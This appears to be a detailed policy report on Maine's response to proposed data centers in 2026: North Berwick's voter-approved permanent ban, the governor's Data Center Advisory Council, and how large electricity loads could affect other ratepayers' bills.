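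## North Berwick's permanent ban

On November 3, 2026, voters in North Berwick, a southern Maine town of about 5,000 people, approved a permanent ban on data centers rather than a temporary moratorium, with 78 percent in favor, The Maine Monitor reported. The ban lasts until the town repeals it, so North Berwick does not face a deadline as Wiscasset does.

No other Maine municipality is known to have adopted a permanent ban, though Eastport's planning board recommended a ban in August. In May, the planning board in Prospect, a small town near Bucksport, had on its agenda an ordinance to prohibit AI data centers, according to the Town of Prospect's *Planning Board*.

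### How a ban differs from a moratorium

Under a ban, a town denies data center applications instead of postponing decisions while it works out its rules, as it would under a moratorium.

| | Moratorium | Permanent ban |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Home rule, within the limits of section 4356 | Home rule, and the zoning statute if the ban is part of the town's zoning |
| What the town has to show | Inadequate rules or overburdened public facilities | No finding of need under section 4356, but zoning must fit the comprehensive plan |
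| Duration | Up to 180 days, renewable | Until the town repeals it |
| Purpose | Time to study and write rules | Keeping data centers out |
| Work afterward | Finish the rules or justify an extension | None required |

### Why the town skipped a moratorium

North Berwick borders Sanford, which had adopted its emergency pause in May. By the end of June, North Berwick officials had decided to send ordinance language directly to the November ballot. They said this could bring a ban sooner than passing a moratorium would (Oss, 2026, *Why North Berwick plans to skip a data center moratorium*).

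Sanford and Scarborough have councils that can pass ordinances, and each adopted a pause within weeks. North Berwick needed a vote of its residents to adopt either a pause or a permanent ban. The North Berwick officials' full reasoning is unclear, but comparing the two routes suggests what they had in mind.

By putting a ban on the November ballot instead of a moratorium, North Berwick got the ban about six months earlier and with one vote instead of two. A moratorium would have begun on November 3 and given officials until May 2, 2027, to study data centers and draft permanent rules. A ban would then have needed a second vote, probably in the spring.

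If the town could have held a special town meeting over the summer, a moratorium proposed on June 30 could have reached voters by September 15 on Wiscasset's 11-week timetable, seven weeks before the ban did. So the officials were probably right that their plan was the fastest way to a permanent ban, but it may not have been the fastest way to stop an application. The town could also have done both, with a moratorium in September and a ban in November, though this would have required an extra meeting.

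Because North Berwick skipped the pause, a developer who had read about the plan could have rushed to apply in the 18 weeks between the end of June and the vote. A retroactivity clause would have reduced that risk, but it is unclear whether the ordinance has one.

Even without a clause, filing an application would not have been enough. Under Maine's rule on pending applications, the planning board would also have had to begin reviewing the project against the town's standards before the vote. A large data center needs engineering plans and a power supply, so a company that was not already well prepared would have struggled to get that far in 18 weeks.

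### What the ordinance covers

The ordinance's definition of a data center and its exceptions are unclear. These details matter more in a ban than in a moratorium that expires within months, because any drafting mistakes stay in force until someone fixes them. For example, North Berwick's large Pratt & Whitney factory, which makes jet engine parts, might have trouble adding a building for its own servers if the ban has no exception for computers that support another business.

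Canterbury, New Hampshire, drafted a short data center ban for its voters in 2026. The proposal would add a definition of a data center to the zoning ordinance and list data centers as a land use "Not Allowed in all zones." In Town of Canterbury's *2026 Warrant Article 4* (2026), the planning board said the ban targeted large-scale commercial data centers and was written not to restrict personal computers or typical home-based businesses.

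A ban can also have a size threshold. On December 15, voters in Mandan, North Dakota, will decide on a ban that would apply at 25 MW. According to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, it would cover multiple data centers whose combined demand reaches that level. That wording addresses a problem LD 307 left open, which is that a developer could divide a campus into smaller buildings to stay under the threshold.

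A size threshold can disappoint a ban's own supporters. In Eastport, the petitioners' text covered only large-scale data centers. At the planning board's hearing, Councilor Karen Raye objected, "We don't want a data center of any size," according to The Quoddy Tides' *Ordinance to ban data centers recommended by planning board*.

### Whether a town may exclude data centers

Maine's home rule law lets a municipality use any power that the Legislature could grant it, unless state law denies that power expressly or by clear implication. A court can find an implied denial only if the local ordinance would frustrate the purpose of a state law. A developer challenging North Berwick's authority to ban data centers would therefore need to identify a state law whose purpose the ban would frustrate.

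It would be difficult to show that state law overrides North Berwick's ban. The Legislature has expressly barred towns from excluding manufactured housing, but it has passed no similar protection for data centers, and in LD 713 it took tax incentives away from them. Governor Mills praised the Jay project in her veto message, but that message does not have the force of law. South Portland's successful defense of its ban on loading crude oil also suggests that a Maine municipality can prohibit an industrial activity outright, even one with a state license.

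Some states make it harder for towns to ban a lawful business everywhere within their borders. Pennsylvania's courts, for example, expect a municipality to justify such a ban. Maine's highest court has not clearly adopted this rule. A developer could ask it to, and a town-wide ban would be a natural test case.

### The comprehensive plan

A developer would probably do better with an argument based on the town's comprehensive plan, which sets out its long-term goals for land use. Maine law requires a zoning ordinance to be consistent with that plan. If North Berwick's plan encourages new industry or a larger tax base, a developer could argue that banning a whole industry contradicts it.

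But comprehensive plans usually have conflicting goals. A plan that encourages business may also call for protecting groundwater and rural character, and a town can reasonably give those goals more weight. Maine courts ask whether the town could have found the ordinance to be in basic harmony with the plan as a whole, so the ordinance doesn't have to serve every goal. The town would therefore have the advantage unless its plan specifically favored data centers.

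The requirement might not apply. State law defines a zoning ordinance as one that divides a municipality into districts and regulates them differently. Adding data centers to a zoning table, as Canterbury proposed, is clearly a zoning change. But a separate ordinance that prohibits them everywhere treats every district alike, so North Berwick could argue that it isn't zoning. It is unclear which form the town used. Checking the ban against the plan before the vote would have been safer either way, since a court might reject that argument.

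A zoning change must also follow the right procedure, and a mistake there can give a developer an easier argument than any based on home rule. In Eastport, planning board chair Michael Morse said the board had to review any ordinance that affected zoning and advise the council, according to The Maine Monitor's *Eastport Planning Board recommends city adopt ordinance to permanently ban data centers*. Sarah Strickland, who lives in nearby Robbinston, said at the hearing that this careful review would limit the city's liability if the developer sued.

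### How a challenge might go

A developer would probably apply for a permit, receive a denial and ask a court to declare the ban invalid. Besides arguments about home rule and the comprehensive plan, the developer could raise constitutional claims, including that the ban is irrational or treats data centers unfairly compared with factories that use as much power or make as much noise. Courts usually defer to towns on economic regulation, and concerns about electricity, water and noise would probably be enough to defeat that claim.

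The developer could also claim that the town had taken its property without compensation. That claim is weak if the owner can still use the land for housing, farming or another business. The claim is somewhat stronger against a ban than against a pause, because an owner can wait out a pause. In 2002 the US Supreme Court held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, partly because it was temporary.

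A court ruling striking down the ban might not help the developer much, because the project would still need to pass the town's ordinary review. North Berwick could also respond with a moratorium, and it would have a good case for one if the ruling left it without any data center rules.

It is unclear whether anyone has challenged North Berwick's ban, or what legal advice the town received before the vote. A lawsuit would need a plaintiff with something at stake, and North Berwick is not known to have had a data center proposal.

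### Certainty or time to learn

The best argument for a ban is that it settles the matter for a town that has already made up its mind. Neighboring Wells approved a 180-day pause on the same day, so its officials now have to write rules by May 2 or hold a hearing and justify an extension, possibly more than once. North Berwick's officials can work on other things. A ban also gives developers a clear answer, whereas a pause may encourage them to come back in six months.

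Opponents of bans say that towns are deciding too early. When Holyoke, Massachusetts, was considering its ban in June 2026, Councilor Vacon argued that the council should gather more information first, according to Athol Daily News' *Holyoke first in state to ban development of AI data centers* (2026). The mayor said a data center would not affect the city's energy costs or water supply. If he was right, some of the harms the ban was meant to prevent would not have occurred anyway, and a few months of study might have shown that.

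A person can also oppose one project without wanting to ban them all, because data centers vary so much. A ban without a size threshold excludes both a 300 MW campus and a small, air-cooled data center that uses power already available at an old factory.

Nottingham, New Hampshire, has taken the opposite order from North Berwick, starting with a pause and possibly moving to a permanent ban. In September its voters approved a year-long pause by 1,335 to 143 after a developer withdrew a proposal. The planning board chair, Drew Stevens, said the year would let the town consider zoning changes that could include a permanent ban, according to WSHU's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026). Maine towns can also pause first, but only for 180 days at a time. Hollis, also in York County, is scheduled to vote on a 180-day pause on December 8. Its select board lowered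 the size threshold from 25,000 square feet to 2,500 in November, McCauley reported, and the area counted includes access roads and parking lots.

Because North Berwick had skipped the moratorium, residents who wanted only a temporary halt had to choose between a permanent ban and no halt at all. The size of the majority therefore doesn't show that residents preferred a ban to a pause. Voters elsewhere have backed both kinds of limits. According to McCauley, US voters had decided 47 data center measures in 2026 by November 13. Of these, 46 limited development and one favored it.

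A first pause is legally safer than a ban because section 4356 expressly allows it and it delays a developer by only a few months, but that advantage shrinks with each extension. A carefully drafted ban is more honest than repeated pauses if a town is firmly opposed to data centers, while a town that is still undecided should start with a pause. North Berwick's choice was reasonable if officials had good grounds to think residents were firmly opposed, and the 78 percent vote suggests that many were.

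### How voters could undo the ban

A town vote cannot bind later votes, so North Berwick can repeal or amend its ban the same way it adopted it. The select board can put the question on a warrant, or residents can force a vote by petition. State law requires a petition to have signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the town at the last election for governor, which took place on the same day as the vote on the ban.

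At the same turnout, a repeal would require more than a third of the people who voted for the ban to switch sides. That could happen if a developer offered a project with large tax benefits, or if residents concluded from the Advisory Council's report that rules could prevent the harms they fear.

Voters could amend the ban without repealing it, by allowing data centers below a certain size, or only in an industrial district and under strict limits on noise and water. An amendment like that would let one project go ahead without opening the rest of the town to data centers.

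A developer who wants to build a data center covered by the ban has to persuade a majority of North Berwick's voters to change the law before the planning board can approve the project. Eastport's petitioners proposed an ordinance that would have given voters there a similar say. The Quoddy Tides reported that the city's lawyers rejected it, in part because Eastport can call elections only under its charter. North Berwick avoids that problem because its voters already pass the town's ordinances.

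## The Maine Data Center Advisory Council

Governor Mills created the Maine Data Center Advisory Council on April 29, 2026, the day the House failed to override her veto of LD 307. The council studies data centers and advises the governor and the Legislature, but it has no power over any project. It first met in June and released draft recommendations in the first week of December.

### The executive order

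In *Executive Order 5*, Mills directed the council to offer "strategic input," help state agencies plan together, and evaluate policy tools for large-scale data centers. She set four goals: protecting ratepayers (utility customers), keeping the electric grid reliable, minimizing environmental impacts, and enabling "responsible and appropriately sited economic development." She did not rank them, so members have to decide, for example, how much strain on the grid to accept in exchange for new tax revenue in a mill town.

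Most of this wording comes from LD 307, whose goals Mills endorsed in her veto letter. Her order leaves out the bill's list of eight tasks, including the one on nondisclosure agreements. The Advisory Council may take up any of these tasks but is not required to.

Mills also left "large-scale" undefined, so it is unclear whether the Advisory Council's scope includes sites as small as Portland's 3 MW data center. The Coordination Council proposed in LD 307 would have studied data centers of every size, because the bill's 20 MW threshold applied only to its pause.

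Mills wrote in the order's preamble that the state must reduce risks "without precluding or delaying responsible ongoing local efforts and development activities." That fits her support for the Jay project. The order doesn't forbid the council from recommending a pause, but a pause would be the kind of delay that Mills wanted to avoid.

### What the council cannot do

The council cannot pause, approve or refuse a project. A developer does not have to notify the council or wait for its report. For example, state regulators will decide on JGT2's new permit applications for Jay, and the council has no part in the decision.

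Some council members have authority through their regular jobs. Melanie Loyzim, one of the two co-chairs, runs the Department of Environmental Protection, which issues environmental permits. But she must decide permit applications under existing law, whatever the council recommends.

The council may propose legislation, which must then be introduced and passed. According to *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026), the draft rules would remove several incentives that developers often seek.

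The council must submit its final report by January 29, 2027, and will dissolve 30 days after submitting it unless the governor extends its work. If it submits the report on the deadline, it will dissolve on February 28. Hannah Pingree will be governor by then, so she will decide whether to extend it. Without an extension, the council will probably dissolve before legislators finish debating its recommendations, though individual members could still testify.

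### Comparison with LD 307's Coordination Council

| | Coordination Council (LD 307, vetoed) | Advisory Council |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | State law | Governor's executive order |
| Size | 14 | 17 |
| Chair | Commissioner of energy resources | Commissioners of energy resources and environmental protection |
| Required meetings | At least five | None |
| Public comment on draft findings | Required | Not required, but under way in December |
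| Public records and meetings law | No exemption | Exempt |
| Money | $95,000 for technical help and facilitation | No amount in the order |
| Report due | February 1, 2027 | January 29, 2027 |
| End date | None in the bill | 30 days after the report, unless extended |
| Moratorium | 20 MW and above, until November 1, 2027 | None |

The Advisory Council has done much of what LD 307 would have required. It had scheduled six meetings by early October, not counting two listening sessions. The public can now comment on its draft report, as Budion reported in *In draft report, advisory council says Maine needs thorough protections* (2026). But the co-chairs, who schedule the meetings and set the agenda, chose to take these steps. Under LD 307, residents could have pointed to a legal duty if the council had skipped them.

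The biggest practical difference is that there is no statewide moratorium, so large projects can go ahead during the Advisory Council's study and afterward unless a local pause or ban stops them.

### The 17 members

Mills's office first described a 15-person council, because the order lists 15 kinds of member. One entry covers both of Maine's large private electric utilities, however, and another calls for at least two private-sector representatives. The council had 17 members when the state announced its launch in May, in the Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *Maine Data Center Advisory Council to Convene on June 3* (2026). These were the members in October:

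| Interest | Members |
|---|---|
| State bodies (7) | Celina Cunningham, energy resources (co-chair); Melanie Loyzim, environmental protection (co-chair); Michael Duguay, economic development; Sarah Curran, governor's policy office; Patrick Scully, Public Utilities Commission; Heather Sanborn, Public Advocate; Andrew Butcher, Maine Connectivity Authority |
| Electric utilities (3) | Craig Nale, Central Maine Power; Erica Young, Versant Power; Amy Turner, Fox Islands Electric Cooperative |
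| Municipalities (1) | Emily Cole-Prescott, City of Saco |
| Tribal nations (1) | Jasmine Lamb, Sipayik Resilience Committee |
| Environmental groups (1) | Jack Shapiro, Natural Resources Council of Maine |
| Labor (1) | Nick Paquet, IBEW 1253, an electrical workers' union |
| Higher education (1) | Giovanna Guidoboni, University of Maine |
| Private sector (2) | Brendan Arbuckle, The Jackson Laboratory, a research institution; Bill Birney, Penobscot General Contractors |

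Mills added the governor's policy office, higher education and the private sector to the council membership set out in LD 307. She dropped the Maine Office of Community Affairs, which left Cole-Prescott in the only seat specifically for local government.

The council includes no legislators and no representative of a water district, a data center company or any of the residents' groups that have fought projects. No member represents a municipality known to have had a data center proposal. Lamb comes closest, since Sipayik is a Passamaquoddy community next to Eastport, where DeepGreen wants to put its underwater data center.

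Seth Berry directs Our Power, a group that favors consumer-owned electric utilities. He complained that the council had one consumer advocate but two representatives of "industry and developers," as well as both big utilities, Budion reported in *New advisory group weighs potential benefits, pitfalls of data centers* (2026).

Part of Berry's complaint applies equally to LD 307, which he supported and which would also have given both utilities seats alongside a single Public Advocate. His objection to the two private-sector seats, which Mills added, is stronger, although neither went to a data center developer. A contractor could profit from building data centers, but so could the electricians' union, which would have had a similar seat under LD 307.

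### Exempt from the public access law

Maine's Freedom of Access Act (Title 1, chapter 13) gives the public a right to attend government meetings and inspect government records. The act lets a governor exempt an advisory body, and Mills's order exempts the council's "records, proceedings and deliberations." LD 307 had no such exemption, so the act would probably have applied to the Coordination Council.

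The order also directs the council to work in a way that is "open and accessible to the public," but only "to the extent practical." A resident would have little chance of enforcing this directive in court because of the exemption.

The Maine Data Center Advisory Council meets on Zoom, where anyone can watch. It posts online its agendas, slides, recordings and summaries, and the written comments it receives. No closed meeting of the full council is known.

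The exemption matters more for what the council does not publish, such as members' emails about a draft or subcommittee notes. A resident could still ask a state agency for its own records, but the state might argue that papers prepared for the council are exempt. Residents of Wiscasset and Lewiston had already objected to officials handling data center projects in private, so the exemption was a poor choice for a body that needed their trust. The council's open meetings also suggest that it did not need the exemption.

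### From the first meeting to the draft

| Date (2026) | Meeting |
|---|---|
| June 3 | Introductions, purpose and scope |
| June 23 | Environmental effects |
| July 9 | Energy |
| August 13 | Community and economic development |
| August 27 | First public listening session |
| September 1 | Second public listening session |
| September 9 | Review of public input; policy options |
| October 7 | Refining possible recommendations |
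| November 12 | Scheduled without a stated topic |
| December 10 | One-hour meeting still to come |

Members disagreed from the start about how hard Maine should try to attract data centers. Arbuckle said at the first meeting that data centers had to be financially viable for their owners, or the state would get no benefits. Sanborn, the Public Advocate, replied that Maine should not compete with other states for them if ratepayers gained nothing. She said the effect on ratepayers had been "catastrophic" in some states that had made themselves attractive to data centers.

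They also differed over whether the state needs new environmental rules, according to a summary of the July meeting, where members discussed what they had heard in June (Maine Data Center Advisory Council, 2026). Existing laws cover wetlands, water withdrawals, wastewater, air emissions and noise. Members wanted to be sure that any apparent gap was real before adding rules, but some thought data centers might need their own rules because the federal government had cut back environmental protections. Environmental Protection staff answered that Maine's rules were strong and did not depend on federal definitions of protected waters.

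In August, Alexander Hubbard of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented evidence on taxes and jobs. His slides, published by the Maine Data Center Advisory Council (2026), cite a Brookings study that found employment rose 4 to 5 percent over five or six years in counties that gained their first large data center. The study also found that simpler methods overstate the effect about threefold. Most of the work is in construction, and few permanent jobs follow.

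Hubbard's most encouraging example was Quincy, Washington, a town of about 8,000 where seven data centers pay 57 percent of local taxes. The town used the money for a high school, a hospital and a library, and its poverty rate fell from 29 to 13 percent over two decades. Hubbard noted that other things also changed in those years. The slides' source for Quincy is a web page from Microsoft, which runs data centers there, so the example needs a more independent source.

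He also described a cost that Maine towns could easily miss. The state's school funding formula treats a town with more taxable property as better able to pay for its schools. A large data center could therefore raise the share of school costs the town has to pay itself, and reduce the gains officials in Jay and Sanford expected.

The August meeting also covered nondisclosure agreements, which Mills had left out of the order. In a 2025 survey that Hubbard cited, 25 of 31 local officials in Virginia had signed one. Pima County, Arizona, now requires 90 days' public notice before its supervisors vote on anything negotiated under such an agreement. Lewiston residents had six days to read the details of their city's proposed deal.

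### Surveys and listening sessions

By August 13 the council had run four online surveys and received more than 800 responses from over 150 towns in all 16 counties. It had also held seven live polls during meetings. Residents could not speak to the council directly until late August. Budion noted in *Advisory group asking for public input on future of data centers* (2026) that the first four meetings had limited public input to online surveys.

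The council then held two listening sessions on Zoom and accepted written comments from August 25 to September 2. The second session, from 5 to 7 p.m., was the only scheduled event outside working hours. Most speakers were worried about data centers, as Budion reported in *Mainers tell advisory council they’re concerned about data centers* (2026).

They often worried about who would pay if things went wrong. Jackie Elliott, who supported a moratorium, thought AI was a bubble and wanted firm agreements in advance so the public would not bear the cost when it burst. Maura McDermott compared data centers to PFAS, the long-lasting industrial chemicals that have contaminated land and water in Maine.

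Karen Raye, the Eastport councilor, said her city had spent scarce tax money on lawyers, hearings and ordinance reviews before federal regulators had accepted DeepGreen's application. "We do not have scientists, engineers or attorneys on staff," she said. Sen. Stacy Brenner, a Cumberland Democrat, agreed that small towns needed help and asked the council to protect farmland, as the Legislature had done when solar developers arrived. Rep. Melanie Sachs wanted a full environmental review of every data center, regardless of size.

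Supporters mostly asked for clear rules and a quick decision. Brett Brockway, who works in housing construction, wanted the state to protect ratepayers, the grid and the environment, "and then let the towns decide." He said some communities "have spent 40 years wondering where the growth went." Remick French, a retired technology executive, wanted the state to identify suitable places in advance, especially old industrial sites. Both men are founders of Maine Vision 2040, an initiative that promotes AI infrastructure, so their comments are weaker evidence that many Mainers share their view than comments from two unconnected speakers would be.

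Amy Davidoff doubted the premise of Brockway's proposal, that the town is the right place to decide, because a data center affects the surrounding area too. "This isn't a one-town deal," she said. Kat Taylor pointed out that Maine's unorganized territories, the areas without a local government, have no home rule and might attract developers for that reason. Residents there cannot pass a moratorium as Wiscasset did.

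### What the responses can and cannot measure

The 800 responses do not show how many Mainers support or oppose data centers, because the respondents volunteered and people with strong feelings are more likely to answer. If Mainers were evenly split and opponents were four times as likely to respond as supporters, 80 percent of the responses would come from opponents. A random sample of the same size would measure statewide opinion to within about 3.5 percentage points.

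More responses would not fix this, since the same people would still be more likely to answer. One person could also have answered all four surveys, so the 800 responses may have come from far fewer people. Organized groups can add to the imbalance. Budion reported that Berry's group helped organize nearly 6,880 letters to officials in favor of LD 307, and a supporter of data centers with a good mailing list could do the same.

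The November votes are better evidence of public opinion, at least in the towns that held them. Wiscasset voted 66 percent for a pause and North Berwick voted 78 percent for a ban, both in ordinary elections that drew people for many other reasons. These results do not represent the whole state, because the towns that held votes may have been more worried about data centers than the rest.

Surveys and hearings help officials find problems they have missed. Taylor's point about the unorganized territories would matter even if no one else in Maine had thought of it.

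### A substitute for action?

Some of the bill's supporters thought Mills was putting off a decision. Maureen Drouin, executive director of Maine Conservation Voters, said the veto was "passing the buck to the next Governor," who would have to control large data centers after they had arrived.

Mills's AI task force had not done the council's work, though Sachs had argued that it had already called for a plan. The Maine Department of Energy Resources, which took part, told legislators that the group's report "wasn't a deep dive into the energy impacts" and had left ratepayer protection and siting for further study.

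Mills agreed that the matter was urgent. She wrote in her veto letter that "this work should commence without delay," and when she signed the order she said it "starts today." The council met five weeks later. Mills got the study started sooner than LD 307 would have, since the bill would not have taken effect until about the end of July, and the council had held three meetings by then.

An early start does not resolve Drouin's objection, which was about what developers could do in the meantime. JGT2 filed its new applications for Jay about three weeks before the council released its draft. Regulators will have to use Maine's existing permitting rules if they decide on those applications before the Legislature acts on the final report.

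## Who pays for the electricity a data center needs

A town can block a data center on its own land, but its residents may still help pay for one elsewhere through their electric bills. Utilities spread most of their costs over everyone they serve, and the six New England states share the cost of the main transmission lines. Customers in Wiscasset or North Berwick could therefore share any increase in electricity costs from a data center that another town approved, even though they had no vote on the project and the host town would collect the property tax.

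The Public Utilities Commission (PUC) and federal regulators decide who pays. In 2026 the PUC opened an inquiry into data centers, and federal regulators ordered New England's grid operator to justify its rules for very large customers. Neither proceeding is known to have finished.

### Supply prices and the cost of wires

A large data center can raise either of the two main charges on a Maine electric bill: supply, which pays for the electricity itself, and delivery, which pays for the lines and substations that carry it.

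Supply prices depend on a wholesale market run by ISO New England, the nonprofit operator of the regional grid. Power plant owners offer electricity at a price, the operator takes the cheapest offers first, and the last offer needed to meet demand sets the price they all receive. If a data center adds demand without a new power plant to supply it, the operator may have to take a more expensive offer, which raises the price for every buyer. Owners also earn capacity payments for promising that their plants will be available when demand is highest, and extra demand can raise those payments too.

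About 90 percent of Maine's residential customers buy the standard offer, a default electricity supply priced through a PUC auction, according to the Maine Data Center Advisory Council. An increase in wholesale prices would reach them later, when suppliers built it into their next bids. A data center near Boston could also cause such an increase, because it draws on the same wholesale market. Northern Maine, including the project site at the former Loring Air Force Base, is an exception because its grid connects to New Brunswick instead of the rest of New England.

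Delivery costs rise when a utility has to build infrastructure. The largest customers usually connect directly to the high-voltage transmission system, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates, while the PUC regulates local distribution lines. ISO New England explained in comments to FERC that the region divides the cost of its transmission network according to each customer's share of peak demand. A new data center would therefore pay part of the existing cost, but it could also require new lines that everyone would pay for.

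A contract can make a developer pay for a substation, but it can't stop the data center's demand from raising the market price of electricity. Preventing that increase takes new generation or a customer willing to cut back when power is scarce.

### A stranded substation

A stranded asset is utility equipment built for a customer who leaves or never arrives, whose cost others may have to pay. (Maine bills already include a charge for "stranded costs," but it mostly covers certain state programs and policies.)

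Suppose, using invented numbers, that a utility spends $60 million on a line and substation for one data center. It plans to recover this from the data center at $2 million a year for 30 years. The data center closes after five years, having paid $10 million, and nobody else needs the equipment. The remaining $50 million equals $100 for each of the utility's 500,000 other customers. The example leaves out interest and the utility's profit, which would make the real amount higher.

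Regulators could make the utility's shareholders absorb the remaining $50 million. But they generally let a utility recover an investment that was prudent when it was made, so the other customers would probably pay. How much they pay depends on the contract:

| Contract with the data center | Paid after closing | Left for other customers | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $0 | $50 million | $100 |
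| Must pay for at least 10 years | $10 million | $40 million | $80 |
| Exit fee for the full balance; company can pay | $50 million | $0 | $0 |
| Same exit fee; company is bankrupt but left $20 million in collateral | $20 million | $30 million | $60 |

Without a contract, each customer would pay $100, or $4 a year over the remaining 25 years. That is a small amount, but customers would get nothing for it, and a second failed project would double it. At a smaller utility, with 50,000 customers instead of 500,000, the same substation would cost each customer $1,000.

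A developer may set up a separate company with few assets for each project, and an exit fee is worth little if that company goes bankrupt and cannot pay it. Fred Robinson told Wiscasset that the facility would pay for new transmission lines, but that promise would have protected no one without a contract and collateral.

The risk is lower where the equipment already exists. Tony McDonald says the Jay mill can draw 82 MW with no changes to the grid. If he is right, a data center there could close without leaving a new substation behind, but it could still affect supply prices while it ran.

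### Large-load tariffs

A tariff is a utility's published set of rates and terms. A large-load tariff adds terms for customers above a certain size, so the utility doesn't have to negotiate each protection from scratch. A report on North Carolina's options counted 33 utilities in 25 states with such tariffs, according to WFDD (2026). *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research showing that their number has risen sharply since early 2025.

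An upfront payment protects other customers best. If the data center in the example had paid the $60 million before construction, the utility would have had no money at risk. But a developer has to raise the money before earning anything, which favors large companies.

A minimum charge makes the customer pay for most of the power it reserved, even if it uses less. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a data center reserves 50 MW and the minimum is 80 percent. If it draws only 20 MW, it still pays for 40 MW. This discourages developers from reserving far more than they need, because excess reservations could lead a utility to build too much. A ramp schedule, which sets how quickly the customer's demand will grow, also helps with this problem.

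A customer pays an exit fee if it leaves before the contract ends. The fee works best if it falls along with the unpaid cost of the equipment and if the utility holds collateral for it.

The size threshold matters as much in an electricity tariff as in a moratorium. In May 2026 Oregon's regulator approved a tariff for Portland General Electric customers above 20 MW, according to Dorsey's *May Energy Law Month in Review*. Maryland's draft rules start at 100 MW, which the state's consumer advocate, OPC, called too high because much smaller data centers can impose significant costs. A 100 MW threshold in Maine would exclude the 82 MW Jay project and the Lewiston and Loring projects. OPC also objected to letting utilities choose the form of collateral, because the regulator would then lose control over its quality.

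The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) looked at how other states handle stranded costs and identified large-load tariffs as the most powerful tool. That judgment rests more on the tariffs' design than on their results, because many are so new that few, if any, have been through the early closure of a large data center.

### When a large customer lowers rates

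A data center can also reduce other customers' bills. Much of the cost of a power grid is fixed, so a utility that sells more electricity over the same wires can charge less for each unit.

Suppose a hypothetical utility's network costs $500 million a year and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours. If every customer pays the same delivery rate, that rate is 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A new data center then uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year, a constant draw of about 57 MW. If the existing lines can carry the added load, the rate falls to about 4.8 cents, and a home using 7,200 kilowatt-hours a year saves about $17.

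The saving disappears if the data center needs new equipment that costs $25 million a year, the same amount it pays in delivery charges. It also disappears if the extra demand raises the supply price by about a quarter of a cent per kilowatt-hour. Other customers save money only if the data center pays more than it adds to the cost of the network, has little effect on supply prices, and stays long enough to pay for whatever the utility built. A discounted rate would shrink the saving.

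Maine meets one of these conditions better than most states. State energy officials told the Advisory Council in July that Maine's electricity demand has fallen over the past two decades and that closed factories have left grid equipment underused. *ME Energy Landscape for 2026*, a presentation by Efficiency Maine, which runs the state's energy efficiency programs, cites research by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle that found higher electricity demand may lower retail prices in the right circumstances. The North Carolina report reached a similar conclusion about that state, provided it handled the growth well.

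A data center can raise other customers' bills, or lower them by sharing the grid's costs. One at an old mill with spare capacity could plausibly help if it cut its use on the hottest and coldest days. A project like the one Wiscasset discussed would be much harder to serve without raising someone else's costs, because it would average 860 MW on lines that the town's attorney thought could not carry it.

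### The governor's instruction and the PUC's docket

In the first section of the executive order that created the Advisory Council, Mills told the Department of Energy Resources to work with the PUC on protecting ratepayers "as soon as possible," without waiting for the council's report. The two agencies are to guard against higher supply costs, including the cost of building too much new generation, and higher delivery costs, including stranded assets. They are also to promote ways of making data centers pay the full costs they cause. All of these instructions apply only as far as existing law permits.

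On May 20, Celina Cunningham, acting commissioner of the Maine Department of Energy Resources, wrote to Philip Bartlett, then the PUC's chair, to request a proceeding to gather information. In the letter, she asked how a large data center would get electric or gas service in Maine, on what terms and how quickly (Maine Department of Energy Resources, 2026). She also asked how many data centers had applied or inquired, and how existing rates divide the cost of serving them among groups of customers.

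Most of the remaining questions are about customer protections. Cunningham asked whether Maine's utilities have large-load tariffs, minimum contract lengths, exit fees, minimum charges or financial security requirements. She also asked what might allow large loads to reduce rates. On the supply side, the department said it would itself examine how to protect customers from higher supply costs and from overbuilding generation.

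The question about inquiries could be the most useful to towns, because utilities may hear from a developer long before residents do. A developer needs to know whether the grid can serve a site. Some of the answers may be confidential. Cunningham asked the PUC to share such information with her department where appropriate, and wrote that the public should understand the purpose of any confidentiality.

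The PUC opened docket 2026-00142, an informal investigation into the effects of data centers and ways to shield other customers from rate increases. It took comments through June 29 and said it would consider later ones. Acadia Center, a clean energy advocacy group, and the Natural Resources Council of Maine filed joint comments on June 26 (Berman and Poplavska, 2026, *Acadia Center Submits Comments Regarding Data Centers in Maine*). The comments focused on clean energy, changes in how utilities operate, and community engagement. It is unclear how the utilities answered the questions about pending applications and existing protections.

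In September, the Maine Public Utilities Commission (PUC) online calendar listed a workshop in the docket. By early December, the PUC was not known to have issued an order or required a utility to adopt a large-load tariff. The order that called for action "as soon as possible" had so far led to an inquiry. That is a reasonable first step for a state with no large data centers, but the response would look slow if regulators approved the Jay project before any new protections existed.

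### The July 9 council session

At the Advisory Council's energy meeting on July 9, Ian Hoffman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory said data centers used 4.7 percent of US electricity in 2024 and were projected to use 11.8 percent in 2030. New England has had little of this growth because its land and power are expensive. Hoffman thought Maine's distance from population centers and fiber routes would also deter developers, but that its cold climate, water and relatively cheap land might attract them.

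Melissa Winne of ISO New England, the regional grid operator, said large loads would have little effect on the region before 2027 or 2028. In the longer term, the operator expects them to add 110 to 130 MW to peak demand and to use about 800 gigawatt-hours a year in the early 2030s, rising to about 1,000 in the 2040s. The operator put the region's summer 2026 peak at 25,228 MW (Johnson 2026, *ISO New England Regional Update*), so the expected increase is about half of one percent of that peak.

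The forecast is so low partly because of how the operator makes it. ISO Newswire's *ISO-NE establishes forecast framework for data centers, other ‘large loads’* (2026) explains that many proposals are speculative, so the operator looks at which development hurdles each has cleared. Only two projects in New England had reached formal study, with a combined maximum of 285 MW. One is a 200 MW data center in the Boston area and the other is an 85 MW electrification project in Connecticut, according to New Project Media's *ISO-NE debut large-load forecast shows dearth of data center projects*.

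Neither is in Maine, so the forecast is weak evidence about what a Maine project would do. Jay's 82 MW would be about three-quarters of the 110 MW the operator expects from the whole region. Sanford Woods, at 300 MW, would be more than double that regional total if it ever connected to the grid. The operator is probably right to leave out projects at such an early stage, but even one of them could make the forecast obsolete.

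Cunningham told the council that adding large loads without adding supply can raise prices for everyone in the market, including Mainers. One possible remedy is to require data centers to provide their own generation. A council member pointed out that a new power plant can take about five years to build, while a data center may want to open within 18 months. Prices could rise in the meantime. Another member noted that the largest developers often plan about 15 years ahead, which would leave time to build both.

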